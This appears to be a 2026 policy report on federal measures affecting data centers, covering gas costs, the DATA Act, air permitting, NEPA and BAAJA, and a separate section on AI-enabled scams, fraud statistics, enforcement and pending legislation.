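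Nobody seems to have measured what this would do to gas prices. Suppose the price rose by 50 cents per million British thermal units, the standard unit for gas. A typical gas plant uses about seven of those units to make a megawatt-hour of electricity, so each megawatt-hour would cost $3.50 more. An average household would pay up to $37 more a year, or about $3 a month, if gas plants set the price of electricity in every hour.

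Data centers on the grid also increase demand for gas, so on-site generation is responsible for only part of the increase. But a typical on-site engine burns very roughly 40% more gas than a modern combined-cycle plant to produce the same electricity. The effect on other customers may be small in places like West Texas, which has plenty of gas but too few pipelines to carry it away. A data center there may use gas that would otherwise have been hard to sell.

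Developers also compete with utilities for turbines, and the data-center boom is one of the main reasons turbines are in short supply. The average cost of power from a new combined-cycle plant rose from $78 to $90 per megawatt-hour in a year, according to a study by the financial firm Lazard reported by Gas Outlook (2026). A utility that has to wait until 2031 for a turbine can't do much about high capacity prices before then. Developers that use engines or fuel cells compete less with utilities, which buy few of them.

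Food & Water Watch's *False Promises, Deceitful Accounting of Data Centers’ “Bring Your Own Power” Pledges* (2026) objects that families near an off-grid site would still face air and water pollution.

### The DATA Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wants to make off-grid power easier to sell. His *DATA Act of 2026*, introduced in January, would create a new kind of supplier, the "consumer-regulated electric utility", exempt from the Federal Power Act, including its rules on rates, mergers and reliability. To qualify, a supplier would have to be new, serve only customers that no electricity retailer had served before, and have no physical connection to the grid, even for backup. It would lose the exemption immediately if it later connected to the grid.

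Cotton argues that AI should not grow "at the expense of Arkansans paying higher energy costs", according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton. Nick Begich of Alaska, who introduced the House version on 21 April, says in a statement from the Office of Congressman Nick Begich (2026) that a "grid-of-one" would spare households from subsidizing new demand. Energy Central's *Coalition Letter in Support of Removing Federal Barriers to Off-Grid Power* reports that fifteen conservative and libertarian groups also urged the Senate to pass the bill. Mike Jacobs of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Utility Dive that it would be "Good for the public, good for the extremely confident developers", because the developers would have to deal with any problems themselves. He expected utilities to oppose it because they would lose potential revenue.

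The energy consultant Rao Konidena has criticized a similar New Hampshire law, saying that few would use it because most suppliers and customers want grid backup. He also argues that if many large customers did leave the grid, households and small businesses would have to cover more of its fixed costs. That objection is weaker against Cotton's bill, which covers only new demand. Other customers could miss out on future contributions to those costs, but they wouldn't lose any they already receive.

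Foley Hoag's *The DATA Act of 2026 and the Future of Data Center Development* predicts that the exemption from reliability standards will be controversial. If a private system serves one data center, a blackout mainly affects that data center. But the bill doesn't limit customers to data centers or factories, so new homes on the same site could apparently depend on a private system too.

The bill may also change less than either side suggests. A company that sells power directly to a data center over a private line within one state is already largely outside FERC's authority. The bigger obstacle is often the local utility's monopoly under state law, and the bill would leave both that monopoly and state and local permit requirements in place. Ohio, Utah, West Virginia, Oklahoma and New Hampshire passed their own laws in 2025 to make self-generation easier. Connecting to the grid ends the bill's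 exemption, so it doesn't suit most developers, who are planning bridge power, meaning on-site generation to use until they can connect.

A separate Senate bill from February 2026 would require new data centers to use off-grid power. Ari Peskoe of Harvard told Axios that the bill would stop utilities from shifting costs to the public because they could no longer connect new data centers (*Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences*, 2026). It would also rule out cases in which a large customer lowers everyone else's bills.

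Neither version of the DATA Act appears to have had a committee vote. House leaders chose eight energy bills for a subcommittee vote in June, including the Ratepayer Protection Act but not the DATA Act, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairmen Guthrie and Latta Announce Energy Subcommittee Markup of Eight Bills*. PolicySoup's tracking page for the House version, *H.R. 8400*, lists no activity since the bill went to committee. Both versions will expire with the current Congress, as will the Ratepayer Protection Act.

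## Which federal permits does on-site power need, and what is changing?

A gas plant for a data center on private land usually needs one major permit under federal law, a Clean Air Act construction permit, which a state or local agency normally issues. Most of the debate in Congress has been about the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which often doesn't apply to such a plant. On 3 December 2026, Trump signed a large overhaul of federal permitting, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). It should help gas pipelines, power lines and projects on federal land, but it probably does much less for on-site turbines at a privately owned data center.

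### A gas plant on private land

For the 500-megawatt off-grid site described earlier, with 17 aeroderivative turbines on land the developer owns, the county decides whether zoning allows the project. Some states also have to approve the site of a power plant. The developer then needs an air permit. State and local agencies issue most air permits for data centers, under programs that have to meet federal minimum requirements, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's web page *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*.

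Other federal permits depend on the site. A developer that fills in a wetland may need a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and a new interstate gas pipeline needs a certificate from FERC. A power line or access road across federal land needs the consent of the agency that manages the land. Because these are federal decisions, each can require environmental review under NEPA. A developer that picks dry private land beside an existing pipeline can avoid all of these approvals.

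The air permit itself doesn't trigger a NEPA review, even where EPA issues it, because Congress exempted actions under the Clean Air Act from NEPA in 1974.

In March, Trump promised federal approvals within two to four weeks, but this was of limited use to these developers because federal officials don't issue the air permit in most states. Federal rules also require at least 30 days of public comment for major air permits.

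### New Source Review

New Source Review, a Clean Air Act program, requires a company to get a permit before it builds a large source of air pollution. Whether a source counts as large depends on how many tons of a regulated pollutant the site could emit in a year. In areas that meet national air-quality standards, the threshold is 250 tons for most sources and 100 tons for certain industries, including large steam power plants. In areas that fail a standard, the threshold starts at 100 tons and falls to 10 where smog is worst. Regulators add together the emissions of adjacent equipment under common control, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by using many small machines.

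For gas turbines, the pollutant that usually matters most is nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. A turbine that relies only on the design of its burners might emit 25 parts per million. At that rate, 500 megawatts of small turbines running all year would emit roughly 1,900 tons. A catalyst in the exhaust can cut the concentration to about 2.5 parts per million and the total to about 190 tons. (Both totals assume that the turbines burn 9.5 million British thermal units of gas per megawatt-hour.)

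Without catalysts, the developer needs a major permit. The regulator would require the "best available control technology", which it decides case by case, taking cost into account. It might well require the catalysts anyway. The developer would also have to show with computer models that the plant won't cause local air pollution to exceed a national standard.

With catalysts and a binding emissions cap, the same site could stay below 250 tons and apply for a minor-source permit, which states usually issue faster. EPA guidance from 1989 describes how a permit can legally limit a site's emissions. The cap would also have to cover carbon monoxide and other pollutants.

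In an area with too much smog, a plant emitting 190 tons would still count as a major source. The developer would have to match the lowest emission rate that similar plants had achieved and offset the plant's own emissions with credits for pollution cuts elsewhere. These credits can be hard to find.

For a major permit in an area with clean air, the Clean Air Act gives the regulator a year to decide after receiving a complete application. Preparing the application takes more time, and the developer may first have to collect up to a year of air measurements if good local data don't exist. These delays matter less to a utility waiting five years for a heavy turbine than to a company that could have gas engines on site in one year.

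Even data centers that buy all their power from the grid need air permits for their backup generators. To calculate potential emissions, EPA normally assumes that an emergency generator could run for 500 hours a year. Certain emergency engines may run for no more than 50 hours a year in non-emergency situations. During hot weather in spring and summer 2026, the Energy Department ordered some grid operators and power suppliers to take emergency measures, which could include making data centers run their backup generators as a last resort. EPA says hours run under those orders don't count toward the 50. Keeping the Pledge's promise to make backup generators available in a shortage may therefore depend on an emergency order or a permit that allows longer use.

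### Building before the permit arrives

A developer that needs a major permit must not "begin actual construction" until it has one. In the 1970s and 1980s, EPA interpreted this to cover any permanent on-site work aimed at completing the emissions source, according to Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects*. The agency drafted a narrower interpretation in 2020 but never finalized it. In September 2025, EPA agreed with regulators in Maricopa County, Arizona, that the chipmaker TSMC could build the "core and shell" of a building before it had a permit for the equipment inside.

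On 11 May 2026, EPA proposed to write a similar interpretation into its rules. The ban would apply only to "pollutant-emitting activities", meaning equipment that emits or could emit a regulated pollutant. A developer could clear and grade the land, lay pipes and wires, and construct buildings, but still couldn't install a turbine or pour a concrete pad "specifically and uniquely configured" to support one. EPA (2026) argues that the existing definition has slowed work that has "no impact to human health or the environment".

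The time saved depends on what else the developer is waiting for. If the permit takes 12 months, the building 10, and installing the generators 4, doing these steps one after another would take 26 months. Constructing the building while waiting for the permit would reduce the total to 16 months, provided that the generators arrive by month 12. But if they don't arrive until month 24, the site would open in month 28 whether or not construction could start before the permit was issued.

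The main objection is that building before the permit is issued puts pressure on the regulator. A state official may find it hard to refuse a permit for the last part of a half-finished campus, or to insist that the turbines go somewhere else on the site. EPA responds that developers who build early accept the risk of having to alter or remove what they have built. This isn't fully convincing, because the more a company stands to lose, the harder it will lobby for the permit. But a data hall without turbines pollutes very little, and the regulator could still demand the same controls.

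The public had until 29 June to comment, and EPA still listed the rule as a proposal when it updated its data-center page on 1 October. A final rule would take effect immediately only where EPA runs the program and in states whose own rules incorporate the federal ones, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Data Centers and Air Quality*. Elsewhere, EPA would first have to update the authority it delegates to the state.

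### Temporary turbines

In January 2026 EPA finalized new emission standards for gas turbines. They set a national minimum for each type of machine, while a New Source Review permit sets limits for a particular site. The new standards group turbines by size, efficiency and how much they run.

One category covers "temporary" turbines, which stay at a single location for up to 24 months and burn less than 850 million British thermal units of gas an hour. That limit corresponds to a turbine of very roughly 90 megawatts, so the category includes a 34-megawatt aeroderivative turbine but not a 400-megawatt heavy turbine. To comply, the owner mainly has to keep records of the manufacturer's certification.

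The law firm Greenberg Traurig reads the rule as also giving these turbines relief from related New Source Review permitting. If that reading is right, a company could start up on rented turbines with far less paperwork. The reading may be open to challenge, because the permit requirement comes from a different part of the Clean Air Act than the rule does.

Two years is also a short time for bridge power, since a grid connection usually takes longer.

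A more radical idea is to treat some portable turbines as mobile sources. The Clean Air Act excludes "nonroad engines", such as those in bulldozers and portable generators, from its definition of a stationary source, so they have to meet their own emission standards instead of getting a New Source Review permit. But the nonroad standards that EPA lists for data centers cover only piston engines, so a turbine that EPA reclassified as a nonroad engine could avoid both the permit and those standards.

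| EPA action | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Letter about TSMC's building | September 2025 | Decided one case and signaled a narrower interpretation |
| Turbine standards, including the temporary category | January 2026 | Final |
| Rule on building before the permit | May 2026 | Still a proposal on 1 October |
| Portable turbines as mobile sources | None | Not among the upcoming actions listed on 1 October |

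### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI opened its first Memphis data center in 2024, before the local grid could supply all the power it needed, and brought in gas turbines to make up the difference. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits there, took the view that turbines on the site for less than a year didn't need one. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local opponents, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs in spring 2025. xAI had applied for a permit for 15, and the county granted it that July.

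The law center estimated that the 35 turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, several times the threshold for a major source. This is plausible, since the turbines had a combined capacity of about 421 megawatts and at 25 parts per million would emit about 1,600 tons if they ran all year. Some may have run much less, which would make actual emissions lower.

The air measurements are less conclusive. Researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, found in satellite data that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide near the site had risen 79% since xAI arrived. But peaks vary a lot with the weather, and the area has other large polluters, including an oil refinery. A contractor for the city tested the air on two days in June 2025 and found no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured. It didn't measure ozone, the main ingredient of smog, and two days are too few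 to judge a year's exposure.

xAI then expanded across the state line to Southaven, Mississippi, where it again relied on turbines that it treated as temporary. The civil rights group NAACP sued under the Clean Air Act's citizen-suit provision, which lets private parties take an alleged polluter to court. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, and the Southern Environmental Law Center represent it. They argue that 50 turbines at the Mississippi site are not temporary sources and need full New Source Review.

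On 15 June 2026 the Justice Department filed a brief claiming a constitutional right to intervene and, in effect, preempt the lawsuit. Greenberg Traurig expects "sweeping implications" for citizen suits if the department succeeds. The department's best argument is presumably that the Constitution makes the president responsible for enforcing federal law. But Congress created citizen suits largely for cases where the government doesn't enforce the law, and they would be of little use if the government could stop them whenever it chose.

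Much of the evidence that on-site gas power can be built quickly comes from xAI, which owned most of the on-site power running at US data centers in mid-2026 and started running turbines before it had permits for them. A developer that waited for a major permit would have taken longer.

### When NEPA applies

NEPA requires a federal agency to study a project's environmental effects before it approves, funds or hosts the project. The agency may still approve a harmful project after the study. If a type of action normally has little effect, the agency can use a "categorical exclusion" and skip the detailed work. Otherwise it writes a fairly short environmental assessment or, for projects with significant effects, a full environmental impact statement. The median impact statement took 2.2 years in 2024, according to *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (Camacho, Glicksman,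 Andreen and colleagues, 2026), a letter from environmental law scholars to House leaders. The scholars say this was 28% faster than in 2020, when the median would have been about three years.

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order meant to shorten federal reviews for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts or cost at least $500 million, and for the power plants, pipelines and transmission lines that serve them. He told agencies to identify categorical exclusions they could use and to presume that federal funding of less than half a project's cost doesn't trigger NEPA. He also wanted the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to make land available. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

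Building on federal land can require more review, however. A developer needs the agency's approval to lease the land, so NEPA applies, while an identical plant on private land might avoid it. Federal sites may still be worth the extra review if they already have power lines and water and have few neighbors.

An executive order also can't change what NEPA requires, and the next president can revoke the order. Trump's order revoked one that Joe Biden had signed on the same subject six months earlier.

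### From the SPEED Act to BAAJA

In December 2025 the House passed the SPEED Act by 221 votes to 196. It would have narrowed what a NEPA review has to cover, given opponents 150 days to sue, and made it harder for a court to stop a project because of a flawed review.

The bill stalled in the Senate because of a dispute over renewable energy. The Trump administration had been obstructing wind and solar projects, and a few days after the House vote it suspended five offshore wind farms already under construction. Democrats saw little value in faster permits if the president could cancel the ones he disliked. Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse, the senior Democrats on the Senate's energy and environment committees, broke off talks.

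They later returned to the negotiations and, on 30 September 2026, introduced BAAJA with Republicans Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee. ClearPath Action's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026) describes it as building on the SPEED Act and other bills that had passed the House. In return, Democrats got the protection they wanted for permits already granted. The senators' text became law instead of the House Republicans' POWER Act.

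The Senate passed BAAJA 62 to 33 on 19 November (Geman, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*, 2026). Oil and gas companies, renewable-energy developers, manufacturers and the AFL-CIO, the country's main labor federation, supported it. Many environmental advocates and several tribal groups did not. Some Democrats wanted to wait until the new year, when their party would control Congress, but other supporters doubted that Trump would sign a bill Democrats had rewritten. The House approved the bill on 1 December (White House, *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades*, 2026).

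### What BAAJA changes

The law reduces the number of projects that need a full NEPA review. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) summarizes the bill as the senators introduced it. That version would exclude more types of decision from the definition of a "major federal action", the trigger for NEPA review. An agency could combine two or more categorical exclusions to cover one project. It could also skip its own review if an equivalent one had already been done by a state or tribe or through another federal process. Agencies would have 180 days to revise their procedures. If that deadline is in the final text, it falls on 1 June 2027, so developers may not see the full effect until the middle of that year.

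For on-site gas power, the treatment of pipelines may matter more. Engines and turbines need fuel, so a late pipeline, like the one for the Oracle and OpenAI site in New Mexico, can delay a whole data center. Camacho and colleagues object that the law exempts gas pipeline expansions from review and creates "a fast lane for gas-powered data centers".

BAAJA also limits lawsuits. Opponents of an energy project now have 150 days to sue, down from years, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). Even if they win, they may not be able to stop construction, because the law restricts federal courts' power to halt projects that violate certain laws (Orrick, *The President Signs Law to Speed Transmission Development, Shift Data Center Costs*, 2026). Camacho and colleagues point out that a developer could sue to force a quick approval, but a community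 couldn't get a court to pause a project that had broken the rules on environmental review or historic preservation.

There is a reasonable case for limiting when courts can stop a project, because an opponent can use a minor flaw in a long study to delay it for years. The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), which supports the law, calls NEPA reviews "burdensome and vulnerable to litigation". But if a court can't stop a project even after finding a serious violation, the agency has much less reason to do the review properly.

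The limits that the scholars describe probably wouldn't have helped xAI, because they concern environmental review and historic preservation, and the NAACP is suing over a missing Clean Air Act permit.

### Permits that are hard to cancel

The protection for existing permits was the Democrats' main gain and is one of the most disputed parts of the law. A future administration will find it much harder to withdraw a permit. Developers may also be able to recover 50 to 100% of their construction costs from the government if they show a substantial rise in denials for their type of project, according to Camacho and colleagues.

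Earthjustice's *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), written about the original bill, praises its provisions on power lines and clean energy. But it warns that the bill's protection for issued permits covers projects "of all kinds" with a non-federal sponsor, including data centers on public land, and that none of the exceptions would let a new administration withdraw a permit because the previous one had broken the law in granting it. Democrats wanted this protection for wind farms, but it could also keep a badly flawed approval for a gas-powered data center in force.

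Seventeen state attorneys general raised similar concerns in a letter to Senate leaders on 9 November. The climate group C2ES Action acknowledged in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026 (S. 5653)* (2026) that the letter raised "hard questions" and hired the law firm Arnold & Porter to analyze them. It still supported the bill because modeling it had commissioned showed lower electricity prices and carbon emissions from power plants. Camacho and colleagues reply that the most-cited modeling puts household savings at only $50 to $78 a year, and not until 2040. The upper figure is about two-thirds of the $117 a year that data centers were adding to an average PJM household's bill in early 2026.

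Nobody knows yet whether the deal will help renewable energy much. Whitehouse wanted more renewable projects, which Trump has shown little interest in supporting (Portuondo, 2026, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*). A law that makes permits hard to cancel helps wind developers less if the administration is slow to grant them.

### Is it a data-center bill?

Environmental Integrity's *“Permitting Reform” Bill Will Boost Pollution and Data Center Development* (2026) predicts that the bill will lead to more data centers and more gas-fired power plants. Some of the bill's supporters responded that it would not help data centers at all. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) finds that both sides exaggerate. It also reports that within hours of the bill's release, opponents were planning to link it to data centers, which most Americans now dislike.

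Heatmap's view seems right, at least for on-site power. The bill that the Congressional Research Service describes has separate titles for NEPA, clean water, endangered species and historic preservation, but not for the Clean Air Act. The protection for existing permits might cover an air permit issued by EPA, but states issue most air permits. The Framework asked Congress to streamline federal permitting so that AI developers could generate power on site, but Congress has mostly streamlined other permits.

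The law also addresses the Framework's first request, on electricity bills. According to Orrick, it aims to protect other customers from the cost of providing transmission service on the interstate grid to "computational loads", meaning data centers. The Institute for Progress goes further, saying data centers would pay for "every cost they create". That claim looks too broad, because a rule on transmission costs wouldn't offset higher capacity prices, and state commissions still divide each utility's costs among its customers.

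In September, Senate Democrats blocked the optional standard in the Ratepayer Protection Act on the same day that Heinrich and three colleagues introduced BAAJA. Nine weeks later, Congress had passed what appears to be a stronger rule on transmission costs. Democrats lacked the votes for a mandatory law on its own, but they could get one as part of a trade on permitting.

### Which changes would speed up on-site power most?

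For a company that wants power within a year, the new category for temporary turbines probably helps most, because it is already in force and suits the small turbines that developers can get quickly. But a turbine in this category can stay at one location for only two years, and a company that relies on the category to avoid New Source Review could face the same kind of lawsuit as xAI.

For a permanent plant, the proposal on early construction could save up to ten months in the example above. It would save nothing where the turbines arrive late, which is common while manufacturers have long waiting lists. Developers also can't count on it until EPA finalizes the rule and their state can apply it.

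A developer can get a similar benefit under existing law by installing catalysts and accepting an emissions cap that keeps the site below the threshold for a major permit. This costs more, and it doesn't work for very large sites or in areas that already have poor air quality. But it avoids most of the delay and pollution and leaves opponents with a weaker case in court.

BAAJA should matter most for sites that need a new pipeline or are on federal land. In the longer run, it could also reduce demand for on-site power. Most developers turned to on-site generation because the grid was too slow, and some would drop it if a connection took two years instead of seven. Orrick says the law requires regional grid operators to plan transmission lines and power plant connections together at least every two years. The law also gives FERC more authority to approve interstate lines. But new lines take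 many years to plan and build, so these changes won't help data centers due to open in 2028.

None of these changes affects the local vote on whether a data center may be built. In Heatmap's polling, 71% of Americans said they would oppose one near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. In November, voters approved 46 of 47 ballot measures to restrict large data centers, according to Camacho and colleagues. On-site gas turbines may increase that opposition because they add noise and exhaust.

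## What more could the government do against AI-enabled scams?

Tricking people out of money by phone or online is already a federal crime, with or without AI. The government would probably achieve more by stopping payments sooner and paying for more investigators than by raising penalties, because many offenders are abroad and few ever face trial. Most bills specifically about AI scams would raise penalties or create new offenses.

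### From a cloned voice to a payment

A scammer needs a recording of someone's voice to imitate it, and many people have posted one online. Software can copy the voice and make it say anything. The scammer then phones a relative and describes an emergency, such as an arrest or a kidnapping, that supposedly requires money at once. The urgency is meant to keep the victim from checking the story. The scammer asks for a form of payment that is hard to reverse, and accomplices quickly move the money on.

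In July 2026 Deborah Del Mastro told a Senate hearing that scammers had cloned her daughter's voice to demand a ransom. "It was absolutely her voice," she said, according to IANS's *AI Scams Threaten Seniors* (2026). The hearing also covered a fake video of a surgeon endorsing a product.

Investment scams work more slowly. Scammers use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once and to make fake videos of celebrities or executives recommending an investment. The victim sees invented profits on a fake trading site and sends more money. When the victim tries to withdraw money, the scammers demand "taxes" and fees, then disappear.

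### How much do people lose?

Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for about 4% of the losses people reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

| Reported to the FBI in 2025 | All ages | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| All losses | $20.9 billion | $7.7 billion |
| AI-related losses | $893 million | $352 million |
| AI-related complaints | 22,364 | 3,143 |
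| Average AI-related loss | about $40,000 | about $112,000 |

Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the measured AI-related losses. "Distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble, accounted for only a little over $5 million, even though a cloned grandchild's voice is the usual example of an AI scam.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces consumer-protection law, counts imposter scams whether or not they use AI. People reported losing $3.5 billion to them in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. This figure can't simply be added to the FBI's total, because the FTC's database includes reports from nearly 180 sources, among them other government agencies. The agencies' figures also differ widely. For 2024, the FTC recorded $2.4 billion in losses among people aged 60 and over, according to Quartz (2026), while the FBI's figures imply about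 $4.9 billion.

Both totals are too low. An FTC official said in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* that reported losses are only a fraction of actual losses because many victims never report. Some are ashamed, and others don't know whom to tell.

The figures for AI are even less certain. A victim usually can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote a message, and the FBI thinks many people who lose money to investment scams don't realize that AI was involved. But the FBI counts any complaint with "AI-related information", so its figures may also include scams that used no AI, such as a fake investment in an AI company. It has no comparable figures for earlier years, so nobody can use its count to measure how fast AI-enabled fraud is growing. Older people's losses to all internet crime rose 59% in a year, but the data don't show how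 much of that increase AI caused.

### What the law already covers

Federal prosecutors mainly rely on the wire fraud statute, which covers any scheme to get money by deception that uses an interstate electronic communication, such as a phone call or text. They don't have to prove how the scammer produced a fake voice. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or 30 if the fraud affects a bank. Another law adds up to 10 years for telemarketing fraud that targets people over 55.

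The FTC's Impersonation Rule, finalized in 2024, lets the agency sue people who pose as a business or a government agency, and seek refunds for victims and civil penalties. The FTC has brought a dozen cases under the rule and obtained more than $70 million for consumers, about 2% of what people reported losing to imposters in 2025 alone. The rule doesn't cover impersonation of individuals, such as a caller pretending to be someone's grandson. The FTC proposed adding this in 2024, but it still mentioned only governments and businesses when it described the rule in 2026.

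The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates robocalls. In February 2024 it ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law, so callers generally need a person's consent before using one in a robocall. A few weeks earlier, robocalls imitating Joe Biden had urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in a primary. The FCC later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million, using an older ban on disguising a caller's number. The ruling gives regulators another way to act against such calls, but criminals who are already committing wire fraud are unlikely to comply with the consent requirement.

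### The 2026 crackdown

Two weeks before the White House released the Framework, Trump ordered a government-wide campaign against scams in Executive Order 14390, *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (White House, 2026). The order doesn't mention AI, but it covers impersonation and online fraud of every kind.

Trump ordered his cabinet to write a plan within 120 days against the criminal groups that run scam centers, including a new unit to coordinate federal agencies. He told the Attorney General to keep giving these cases priority and to recommend a program that would repay victims from seized money. Countries that tolerate scam centers could face sanctions, visa restrictions or cuts in aid. The order depends on money Congress has already provided, so more funding is one obvious way for Congress to "augment" enforcement, as the Framework asks.

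On 24 November the Justice Department (2026) announced that prosecutors had acted in more than 400 cases against over 800 defendants since the order. At the 2025 rate, Americans would have filed about 326,000 internet fraud complaints with the FBI in that time, about 400 for each defendant. This ratio makes enforcement look a little weaker than it is, because one group can have many victims. In December 2025, for example, Indian police working with the FBI arrested six people over a scheme that had deceived more than 600 Americans.

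The government has also seized nearly $17 billion, according to *US seizes nearly $17 billion in global war on scam rings* (Markovic, 2026). A few huge cases can make up most of such a total. In October 2025, before the order, prosecutors moved to seize about $15 billion in bitcoin from the head of a Cambodian conglomerate. Victims don't get seized money back until the courts decide who owns it.

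Much of the campaign targets groups abroad and the services they use. In September federal agencies acted against Xinbi Guarantee, a Chinese-run marketplace for scammers, and froze $52 million in cryptocurrency in one day, according to the Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026). An operation against West African scammers led to 28 arrests, rescued 117 trafficking victims and removed more than 3.7 million fraudulent accounts, according to Starks's *West African scammers targeted in joint international government-industry operation* (2026). The small number of arrests relative to accounts suggests how hard it is to catch the people involved.

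On 19 November the Justice and Homeland Security departments announced a Threat Disruption Center to sort victims' complaints, map criminal networks and work directly with companies. The center had already moved to take down more than 1,600 scam websites, according to *DOJ, DHS partner on new unit tackling scams and cybercrime* (Greig, 2026). That figure comes from TRM Labs, which supplies the center's technology. It is too early to know whether this work has reduced losses.

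### Longer sentences and new crimes

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act in November 2025. Their bill would raise the maximum fines for mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering to between $1 million and $2 million, and set maximum prison terms of 20 to 30 years for offenders who use AI, according to *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (2025), from Lieu's office. The bill would also criminalize using AI to impersonate a federal official. An earlier version, described in FedScoop's *California lawmakers target AI-fueled fraud in new House bill*, expired with the previous Congress.

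The longer sentences would change little, since wire and bank fraud already carry maximums of 20 and 30 years. Posing as a federal official to get money is already a crime too. To obtain an AI penalty, prosecutors would also have to prove that the defendant used AI, which victims often can't help with. The higher fines might give prosecutors more leverage over accomplices in the United States, but a judge can already fine a fraudster up to twice the victims' losses.

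Harsher penalties also matter less when few offenders expect to be caught. If a scammer has a 1% chance of going to prison for ten years, doubling the chance adds as much expected prison time as doubling the sentence. Research generally finds that the chance of getting caught deters crime more than the length of the sentence does.

The AI Scam Prevention Act, from Senators Amy Klobuchar and Shelley Moore Capito, would ban the use of AI to impersonate any person with intent to defraud. This would cover scams that clone a grandson's voice, which the FTC's rule leaves out. Callers and texters would also have to disclose when they use AI to imitate a human. Probably only honest businesses would comply, but the requirement might give phone companies a clearer reason to block undisclosed AI calls.

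Two similar bills are the QUIET Act, which deals with robocalls, and the AI Fraud Accountability Act. The AI Fraud Accountability Act would also ban posing as an invented person, which would be useful because many romance and investment scammers do this. It also provides for cooperation with foreign police.

The table shows the main bills. The status of those marked "introduced" is from the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated on 3 August. Like the pending energy bills, the introduced bills will expire with the current Congress unless they become law first.

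| Bill | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Fraud Deterrence Act | Higher penalties for fraud with AI | Introduced |
| AI Scam Prevention Act | Ban on AI impersonation with intent to defraud, and disclosure of AI calls and texts | Introduced |
| AI Fraud Accountability Act | Similar ban, plus a working group and foreign cooperation | Introduced |
| QUIET Act | Disclosure of AI robocalls and higher penalties for impersonation | Introduced |
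| Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act | Task force of financial regulators | Apparently still pending |
| GUARD Act | Existing grants for local fraud investigations | Passed the House on 15 September |
| SCAM Act | Duties on platforms that sell advertising | Introduced |
| NO FAKES Act | Control over digital copies of one's voice and likeness | Approved by a Senate committee on 18 June |

### More investigators

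The GUARD Act deals with a common complaint from victims, that their case is too small for federal agents and too complicated for the local police. It would let police departments use money from five existing Justice Department grant programs to hire fraud analysts, buy software and learn to trace stolen cryptocurrency, according to *House passes bill to equip local law enforcement with scam-fighting tools* (Reddick, 2026). An AARP official said victims had told the organization "over and over" that local police lacked the right tools. A version of the bill has been on the Senate calendar since February.

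The bill comes closest to what the White House requested because it would add to existing police work without creating a new crime. Its main weakness is the lack of new money, so a department that spends a grant on fraud has less for something else. Local police also can't arrest someone in Cambodia, but they can find people in the United States who collect cash or open bank accounts for foreign groups, and trace payments while the money might still be recovered.

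Investigators can also save victims money without arresting anyone. In 2025 the FBI identified and warned 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment scams, 78% of whom didn't know they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that its warnings saved them $226 million. Nobody can know exactly how much more they would have sent, but even half the FBI's estimate would exceed everything the FTC has recovered under its Impersonation Rule.

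### Stopping the payment

When a victim reports a transfer quickly, the FBI can ask banks to freeze the money. It did this in 3,900 cases in 2025 and froze $679 million, or 58% of what the criminals had tried to steal. In one case, home buyers wired more than $449,000 to a scammer posing as their lawyers. Their real lawyers tried the receiving bank without success, but when the FBI contacted it, the full amount was still in the account.

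This works well but reaches few victims. Only 642 of the cases involved people aged 60 and over, and their reported losses of $65 million were less than 1% of that age group's total. One reason is that more than half of older people's losses involved cryptocurrency, which a bank can't recall once it has left the account. Instant bank payments are also hard to recover, because the recipient can move the money within seconds.

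Sharing data could let companies act before the money leaves. A bank might see that an 80-year-old customer is about to send $50,000 to a new account, while the phone company sees that she is on a long call from a suspicious number. Neither fact proves much, but together they would justify a delay and a few questions. Banks can already share some suspicions with each other under an anti-money-laundering law, but that arrangement doesn't include phone companies.

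An FBI case shows how a warning can help the next victim. In March 2025 the FBI had a bank freeze an account that had received $1.3 million from a home buyer in Missouri. The next month, a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier warning, the receiving bank contacted the sending bank, which recalled the transfer.

None of the bills in the table would require banks and phone companies to exchange such data. The GUARD Act would let police departments use grants to appoint a contact person for banks. The Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act would create a task force of financial regulators to study how criminals use AI against banks' customers and how banks can use AI to stop them. The task force's report could lead to better rules, but the bill itself wouldn't stop any payments.

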